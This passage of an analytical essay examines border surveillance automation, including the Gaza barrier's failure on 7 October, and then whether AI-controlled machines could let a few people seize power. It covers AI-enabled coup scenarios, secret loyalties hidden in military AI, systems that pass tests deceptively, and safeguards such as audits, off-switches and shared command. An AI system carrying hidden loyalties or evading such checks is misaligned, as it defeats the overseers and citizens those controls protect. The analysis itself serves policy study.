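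Autonomous systems should most clearly reduce the number of people needed to watch screens, and CBP said in 2022 that it expected them to do so. But a February 2026 GAO audit found a shortage of the specialists who watch camera feeds on the northern border, and in August CBP was still working on bonuses to recruit and keep them.

### The Gaza barrier

In December 2021, Israel completed a new barrier around Gaza, with an underground wall to stop tunnels and a steel fence about six metres high above it. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* puts its cost at $1.1 billion and says the 40-mile border had radar, cameras, sensors and remote-controlled weapons. Soldiers in control rooms, many of them young female conscripts, watched the cameras. They could also aim and fire machine guns mounted in turrets along the border, with a commander's approval.

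An army inquiry into the defence of the Gaza border found that the barrier had created a false sense of security and that confidence in it led to fewer troops along the border, according to Ynet. The army was investigating itself, but an outside review later judged the inquiry thorough and reliable, a grade that only nine of 25 inquiries received (Ynet).

The garrison was small for other reasons besides the barrier. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) reports that the army was concentrating on Iran and Hezbollah and kept only the minimum force needed for everyday threats. The army also believed it had badly weakened Hamas in 2021. 7 October 2023 was a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, so many soldiers were at home.

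Hamas attacked at 6:29 that morning under a barrage of rockets. Its cheap drones disabled cameras and remote-controlled guns, leaving the control rooms without much of their view or the means to shoot. A bulldozer broke through the fence near Kibbutz Nirim at 6:30, according to Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*. Observers there had little time to react even with working cameras, because Israel had let the no-go zone along the fence shrink from a kilometre to 100 metres. A vehicle at 20 kilometres an hour crosses a kilometre in three minutes and 100 metres in 18 seconds.

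According to army figures reported by JNS, about 5,500 attackers entered Israel that day and made 114 breaches in the fence, and Hamas used 57 drones. Press accounts of the inquiry reported fewer than 800 soldiers on the border that morning, or about seven for each breach. Many were fighting for their lives in their own bases. At the Nahal Oz outpost, attackers captured seven of the women who watched the cameras. The inquiry into that battle recommended more armoured buildings and combat trenches for border outposts, according to Israel National News.

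The Jerusalem Post, citing an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, quotes a senior officer who said the fence was only supposed to delay attackers by 15 minutes. That is enough if a strong unit is ten minutes away, but it helps little when the soldiers who should respond are too few or already surrounded.

This was not a fair test of the most advanced barrier Israel could have built. Only 122 million of the estimated 5 billion shekels, about 2.4%, went on the fence above ground. Commanders had asked for heavier remote guns, but the army refused because of the cost. One officer told N12 that two robots patrolled the barrier when journalists came and otherwise "did nothing". These officers may have wanted to shift the blame, but the Defence Ministry's reply partly supports them. The ministry said that the fence met its requirements, which did not include stopping a mass attack with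 explosives, and that the sensors gave early warning.

The ministry also says the barrier disrupted more than 30 tunnels and prevented new ones. If so, machines and concrete did a job that would otherwise have taken many soldiers. But the army inquiry found that Hamas responded by planning an attack that didn't need tunnels. In the weeks before the attack, Hamas tested the fence, including by blowing up a beam, without provoking a response.

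The Gaza barrier could probably replace soldiers looking for small groups on an ordinary night, but not the soldiers Israel needed when an enemy who had studied the system attacked in more than 100 places. An army that sizes its garrison for a normal week can therefore seriously underestimate how many people it needs.

### South Korea's sentry guns

South Korea tested a machine that may have been able to fire without an operator. The SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin unveiled in 2006, combined a machine gun with day and night cameras, software that could pick out a person a few kilometres away, and a loudspeaker and microphone for demanding a password. In 2010 the army tried it at a guard post in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two Koreas. The zone is an unusually easy place to use such a weapon because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to be there.

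Accounts differ on what the SGR-A1 could do alone. Some early descriptions mention an automatic firing mode, but a company spokesman said at the time of the trial that it could watch automatically but not shoot automatically. In every account, the army required a person to decide whether to fire.

The record is clearer for a larger South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II. Its maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared it would make a mistake. The company added a lock that required an operator to enter a password and give permission before the gun could shoot, which kept the gun's decision share at zero.

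It is unclear whether South Korea still has sentry guns on the border. It has never published a count, and there is no good public evidence that the army installed them widely after the trial. The army has relied mainly on cameras and fence sensors, and soldiers respond to the alarms.

One man got past that system twice. In November 2020 he climbed the fence from North Korea, and a loose screw kept the sensors from sounding. On 1 January 2022 he climbed back. This time the cameras recorded him and an alarm went off, but the soldiers who went to check mistakenly concluded that nothing was wrong and left. He crossed into North Korea later that night.

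### Poland's border with Belarus

Poland built a steel wall 5.5 metres high and 186 kilometres long on its border with Belarus in 2022, after Belarus began helping migrants to cross. It then added about 3,000 cameras and a network of detection cables along 206 kilometres. The Polish Border Guard recorded about 40,000 attempts to cross illegally in 2021, 16,000 in 2022, 26,000 in 2023 and 30,000 in 2024. Some of the increase after 2022 may be due to cameras recording attempts that patrols would have missed.

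Poland still needed troops at the border after it installed the wall and cameras. People cut through the bars, climbed over with ladders or tunnelled underneath, and guards had only minutes to reach them. In May 2024 a man stabbed a Polish soldier through the barrier, and the soldier later died. That summer the government launched an operation with up to 17,000 soldiers, with about 8,000 to serve at the border and the rest on standby. The 8,000 amount to about 19 soldiers for every kilometre of the 418-kilometre border, in addition to the Border Guard and police.

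In 2025 Polish officials claimed that the barrier was stopping 98% of attempted crossings. By then Poland had also strengthened the steel, closed a strip of land to the public and suspended the right to claim asylum there, so the cameras' effect can't be separated from that of the other measures.

### Stopping and removing people

Where towers cover the border, the presence share for watching is probably close to 100%, since no agent has to stand there. The decision share is also high if it includes choosing which movements deserve a person's attention. The presence share for stopping people is near zero on the American and Polish borders, not counting the crossings that walls and fences prevent. An agent has to find a family in the desert, give them water and drive them to a station, where somebody has to establish who they are.

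Detention and removal take still more people. Guards watch detainees around the clock, officers escort them onto planes and another government has to agree to receive them. Military funds paid for border sensors and for immigration detention facilities in Texas and at Guantanamo Bay, according to a GAO report described by Stars and Stripes (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the American agency that carries out most deportations, said in January 2026 that it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in a year.

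## Could machines replace the people a seizure of power needs?

Present machines could stand in for some of the people that a ruler or a group of plotters would need, mainly those who watch and some of those who shoot. They can't arrest ministers, guard prisoners or run a ministry the next morning. The argument that machines will eventually replace nearly everyone involved is about ten years old, and in its general form it has four premises:

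1. Taking power and keeping it requires many people's cooperation.
2. Machines can do those people's work.
3. Machines obey whoever controls them.
4. Few people control the machines.

If all four premises are true, those few people could take and keep power even if everyone else refused to help. But the premises support this conclusion only if machines can do all the indispensable work and the few control enough machines to defeat or deter whoever controls the rest.

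### Where the argument comes from

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons in 2016 was about their use in war. Heather Roff, a researcher on the subject, asked that year on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, what a dictator might do with them at home. She started from the theory that a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters he can't do without. These include the police and militias who frighten everybody else, and they may become dissatisfied or demand more money. She argued that weapons linked to software that tracks people's movements and online activity wouldn't have to be rewarded, so the leader could intimidate his coalition instead of paying it.

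Roff considered the objection that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. She replied that they may not, and that the outcome would depend on the type of regime, its technology and its access to foreign aid or other easy money.

*Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides by Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, extends the argument to the economy. When factories and armies both automate, ordinary people lose value as workers and as soldiers, so a government has less reason to keep them content. In one of his models, a government uses force when it can take more than the force costs. A government that could take 10 from a region would do better to bargain if repression cost 12, but it would use force if robots cut that cost to seven.

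Gartzke makes an exception for knowledge work. A government can't easily force an engineer to have good ideas the way it can force a miner to dig, so it has to offer rewards. The exception would shrink if AI did the engineer's work too.

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College writing in a personal capacity, want the United States to develop AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They expect its rivals to do so, partly because totalitarian regimes fear their own armies and autonomous systems would make them less dependent on soldiers who might challenge them. The motive is plausible, but the essay gives no example of a regime that bought machines for this reason. Russia's drone branch has so far needed many more people as it has grown.

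Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar go furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups*, arguing that developers could give an AI workforce "singular loyalty", meaning that it would obey one person or a small group above law and institutions. A leader has to earn human followers' allegiance and can lose it, but with enough of these systems he could replace even the people who helped him take power. They think an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy. But it would require AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which they say is far beyond present systems.

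Roff's and Gartzke's weaker versions of the argument only require machines to make repression cheaper or reduce the number of people it takes. A dictator who needs 5,000 loyal police officers instead of 50,000 still depends on people, but he can pay each of them ten times as much on the same budget.

### Operators and mechanics can still refuse

Nearly every armed machine now in use has a human operator. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, lists the limits that human operators place on ordinary weapons: one person can control only one drone, makes decisions at human speed and may refuse an unethical order. A remote drone pilot can refuse to attack a crowd, just as a soldier can refuse to fire his rifle.

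A reader's comment under Roff's post gives the best reply to this objection. Even if riot-control robots still needed a lot of human supervision, a regime could choose and control their operators more easily than it could riot police. There could be fewer operators, and their superiors could watch them more closely through digital records. They could also work in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could keep many unarmed operators in line.

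Distance probably makes refusal less likely in some ways. A crowd can't talk to an operator 30 kilometres away, as the crowds in Beijing in 1989 could talk to the soldiers. But distance may also make refusal more likely, because the crowd can't hurt the operator, so he has no reason to shoot out of fear, and his camera may show him faces that a rifleman wouldn't see clearly. Research on defection doesn't show which effect is larger, because it mostly describes forces that met protesters in person.

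Operators also have an unusually good excuse for shirking. Radio links fail so often in Ukraine that a pilot who didn't want to hit a target could blame jamming, and his commander might believe him. Flight records could expose the lie, but only if somebody had time to check them. A commander could replace one pilot he suspected, but it would be harder to replace 30 who all reported a bad signal on the same evening. Operators working in the same room could also see one another hesitate.

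Mechanics have less immediate power, so their refusal to work would restrain a ruler who has to govern for years much more than plotters who need only a weekend to take power. A company that runs a communications network can have an effect within minutes, as Ukrainian units found in October 2026 when someone abruptly limited their use of Starshield.

### Robots built for the front don't arrest people

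Most of the machines that armies have bought carry supplies, find targets or explode. A seizure of power depends much more on detaining people, occupying buildings and getting officials to follow new orders. Haiti's government has killed more than 1,000 people with drones but still needs police and foreign soldiers to hold the streets. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) explains part of why soldiers are hard to replace: armies have long used machines in place of their muscle, but combat also demands constant judgment on the spot. Police work requires at least as much judgment.

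*AI-Enabled Coups* argues that machines would not have to replace a whole army, because some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson bases this claim on Singh's account of why soldiers join the side that seems to be winning. He suggests that 10% of an automated force could be enough if it were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

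This reply is right about numbers but supports the argument less than it seems to. The few battalions that carried out past coups were made up of people who could tell a minister from his driver and take him away. A small force of flying bombs could not do that. Also, if a coup needs only a small part of the army, the plotters' main obstacle is finding a few hundred people who will keep a secret and then getting everybody else to stand aside, rather than a general shortage of soldiers.

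Davidson's 90% also raises a problem with military robots that stop working when the legal situation is unclear, which an engineer might think is the safest design. Plotters would benefit if the robots that could have defended the government all stopped. Unlike human soldiers who hesitate, who can still change their minds, these robots would stay shut down until someone with the authority restarted them.

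Keeping power also takes more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to more democratic rule because of widespread dissatisfaction. The generals had the guns, but they needed the rest of society to keep the country running. Davidson expects that sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people too. Machines would then have to run hospitals, ports and tax offices without their present staff, a much larger task than replacing a few battalions.

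### Building machines that refuse

Whether machines obey whoever controls them depends on how they are designed. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users want something illegal. They have in mind agents that do computer work as well as human experts. In an article for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, they say governments should require agents in high-stakes public work to refuse to violate constitutional and criminal law. They call agents without this constraint "AI henchmen".

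Without such a design, automation could remove a legal check. According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, present military AI systems just follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If an army removed the operators and kept the software, nobody would check whether the instructions were legal.

But somebody decides what a law-following machine must obey, and can change those rules later. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which a military buys robot soldiers during a dangerous confrontation with a rival. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots then carry out some of the head of state's illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. He thinks this would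 violate the clear intention of the Constitution, whose drafters did not foresee a robot army.

A software update could change the loyalties of every robot of one model overnight. A ruler can also change a human army's loyalties by purging its officers, but this usually takes months or years, and the officers notice. Soldiers also differ from one another, so even when most of them accept an order, one may obstruct it, as Colonel Kim did when he held up the helicopters. A thousand robots running the same software would probably all accept the order or all refuse it.

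It is also hard to build machines that reliably refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that advanced AI systems are trained, not programmed with fixed rules, so developers can't just write a rule that makes illegal conduct impossible. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that a system may obey the law only to avoid a penalty. Researchers don't know how to make a system treat the law as binding in itself, or how to test whether it does, since AI systems tend to find shortcuts through tests. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human concepts, such as intent, that are hard to apply to software.

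The Seoul case shows how hard it could be for a machine to judge whether an order is legal. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to decide that President Yoon should lose his office, whereas a robot at the National Assembly's gate would have had about two and a half hours. An order to stop the assembly's members from voting to end martial law was much more clearly illegal than the declaration itself, though, so a well-designed machine might have obeyed an order to stand at the gate and refused an order to drag people out.

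*AI-Enabled Coups* considers several ways for a machine to settle unclear cases and finds a danger in each. If the machine follows what the writers of its instructions meant, they gain power that nobody else can see. If it defers to a court or committee, the committee could use it to take over. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. Davidson suggests having it predict how supreme court judges would rule if they acted in good faith, although the machine would then need to judge what good faith is.

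Machines that obey the law also protect people only where the law restrains their rulers. General Xu Qinxian broke Chinese military law when he refused to lead his troops into Beijing. A law-following machine in his position would probably have obeyed the order. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised the related objection that the United States began with an illegal separation from Britain, and that machines that always enforce the law might prevent justified changes as well as coups. Davidson agreed that a simple version of law-following could lock in too much of the existing order.

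Some armies may not want machines that can refuse orders. A robot that sometimes rejects lawful orders could get its own side killed, and an enemy might learn how to trick it into refusing. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether anyone should build a destructive system so dangerous that it can't be allowed to disobey. It notes that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war. In 1962, for example, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov helped persuade his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

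### Machines that their owners can't control

The same unreliability could hurt a dictator. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. These states rely on threats to keep people in line, but threats can't make a software agent confess or comply, so the secret police will be unable to coerce an agent that develops in unexpected ways.

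This is a reasonable warning about AI agents that pursue their own goals. It hardly applies to a remotely operated drone, which has no plans that could conflict with its pilot's. A ruler can also switch off, retrain or replace a machine that disappoints him, and he doesn't need to threaten one that works. Davidson says a president who knew his robots were unreliable would be unwise to arm them. But if he wrongly believed they were loyal, they might still help him take power before turning on him.

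Control may also be less concentrated than proponents of the argument assume. In Ukraine, hundreds of units have their own drones, operators and stocks, so nobody could command all of the drones at once. A would-be dictator there would have to win over many commanders, much as he would to control soldiers.

Better coordination software could change this, because an army fights better when its machines share data and act together. The system that connects them then becomes the target for anyone who wants to control or hack them. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that if one company's AI designed most of an army's machines, many of them could share the same flaws. Opponents of a coup could exploit those flaws too, so a plotter couldn't be sure of keeping control of his machines.

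Manufacturers already have access to the insides of the weapons they sell, but Davidson says he knows of no arms maker that has used its own products to stage a coup. He says this is because a company that makes fighter jets still needs the air force's pilots to fly them, and because it has competitors whose weapons it doesn't control. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the need for pilots, and a single dominant AI company could be free of such competitors. That company might give its systems secret loyalties, so that they appeared to serve the army while serving someone else. Davidson thinks these loyalties could be very hard to hide in thousands of complicated machines that military engineers also inspect.

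### Officers, presidents and protesters

The effect of obedient machines depends on who is trying to take power from whom. Machines that obeyed only the government would prevent both kinds of disloyalty that Paine describes: staging a coup and standing aside during an uprising. This would be an improvement if the government were lawful and its generals were not.

Officers who attempt a coup need their units to follow them. If those units were mostly robots that needed an elected government's authorisation to act, the officers would have few forces to lead. American nuclear weapons already have a similar safeguard, electronic locks that prevent the crews who hold them from arming them without a code from higher authority. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups*, so a device that made coups harder would have protected many governments, though by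 no means all of them were elected.

However, the same lock would make a self-coup easier if the president held the only key. Soldiers could no longer stop him from closing parliament by refusing his orders, since he wouldn't need them. Where the army has overthrown several elected governments, machines the generals can't command could be worth that danger. Established democracies have less to gain, because military coups there are very rare and, in Davidson's view, gradual takeovers by elected leaders are more likely. He considers autocracies such as Russia and China more exposed than democracies, since their rulers already have so much power.

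| | Whose refusal can stop it | Effect of machines that obey only the head of government | What present machines add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by officers | Their own troops and the rest of the army | Harder | Little |
| Self-coup | Soldiers, police and officials who receive illegal orders | Easier | Some surveillance and remote force |
| Suppression of protest | Soldiers and police who face the crowd | Easier | The most: surveillance, identification and tear gas from drones |

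Today's machines matter most for suppressing protest. This work goes on for weeks and involves a lot of watching and identifying people, which cameras and software already do well. The comment under Roff's post adds that robots could help a government avoid creating martyrs. An officer who fears for his life may shoot, but one steering a robot from safety can wait or use a less deadly weapon. Fewer deaths would benefit the protesters, but would also deprive their movement of the funerals and photographs that often bring more people into the streets.

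Machines do only part of the work of seizing power. If Belarus repeated its arrests of 2020 and 2021 today, officers would still have to make every one in person. A self-coup depends even more on people, since no robot known to be in service could have dragged lawmakers out of South Korea's National Assembly for President Yoon. Drones add little to a coup by military officers, because its success depends mainly on what other officers believe.

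Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number "very made up". He reached it roughly by giving two uncertain steps a 40% chance each, which makes 16% for both, and treating the result as a ballpark figure. He added that the total might need to be higher because there is more than one route to a coup. The estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it's too rough to use for comparing this risk with others. It also concerns future AI systems, not the drones and robots that armies have now.

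### Safeguards

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. One way is to keep the ordinary chain of command. For example, if 50 junior officers each controlled 20 robots, a general who wanted to use 200 robots illegally would have to persuade ten officers. Another way is to let the robots act as one large group but require several officials to approve orders given to them, perhaps with a court able to veto those orders.

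The protection depends heavily on who appoints those officials. Suppose five people must all approve an order, and each would independently approve an illegal one 20% of the time. The chance that all five approve it is about one in 3,000. If a president fills the posts with friends who would each agree 80% of the time, the chance rises to about one in three. No American rule currently limits how many armed machines one person may command, so this safeguard would need almost entirely new rules.

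Governments could also buy from several suppliers, so that one company's secret loyalties or mistakes would affect only part of the force. The suppliers would need to use different AI systems, since five robot makers that all relied on the same one would share its faults. Davidson also suggests putting two companies' systems in each robot, with one controlling it and the other able to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both. Commanders would probably object that either system could fail in battle, and President Trump's June 2026 memorandum was meant to prevent suppliers from being able to disable weapons.

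A second company's system could do this job without giving the company itself a switch. *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends a remote off-switch that humans control and that works even if the AI doesn't behave as its developers intended. The army would have to protect that switch from the enemy, and the law would have to specify who may use it. If the president alone could use it, it would be useless against a self-coup.

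Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties before an army deploys a system. They would need access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally its training code, because a system built to deceive could behave perfectly in ordinary tests. They could then record a digital fingerprint of the approved version, and the army could check regularly that nobody had altered it. Legitimate updates would also change the fingerprint, so each would need another audit. Davidson considers methods of finding deliberately hidden loyalties important and badly neglected, so a clean audit today would offer only limited reassurance.

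A leader determined to seize power could try to remove any of these protections, but *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that removing some of them, such as a supplier's contract terms, would require other people's consent, and that many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. Trying to abolish a shared-command rule would also warn legislators and officers while they could still respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI becomes superhuman. Politicians have more reason to accept limits on whoever controls such systems while they don't know who that will be.

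The simplest proposal in *AI-Enabled Coups*, offered tentatively, is to ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Only human forces would then deal with a domestic uprising, and they could refuse. A government might evade the ban by calling protesters foreign agents, or by keeping a human operator who approves everything. The ban also works only if the state still has enough soldiers and police to manage without the machines.
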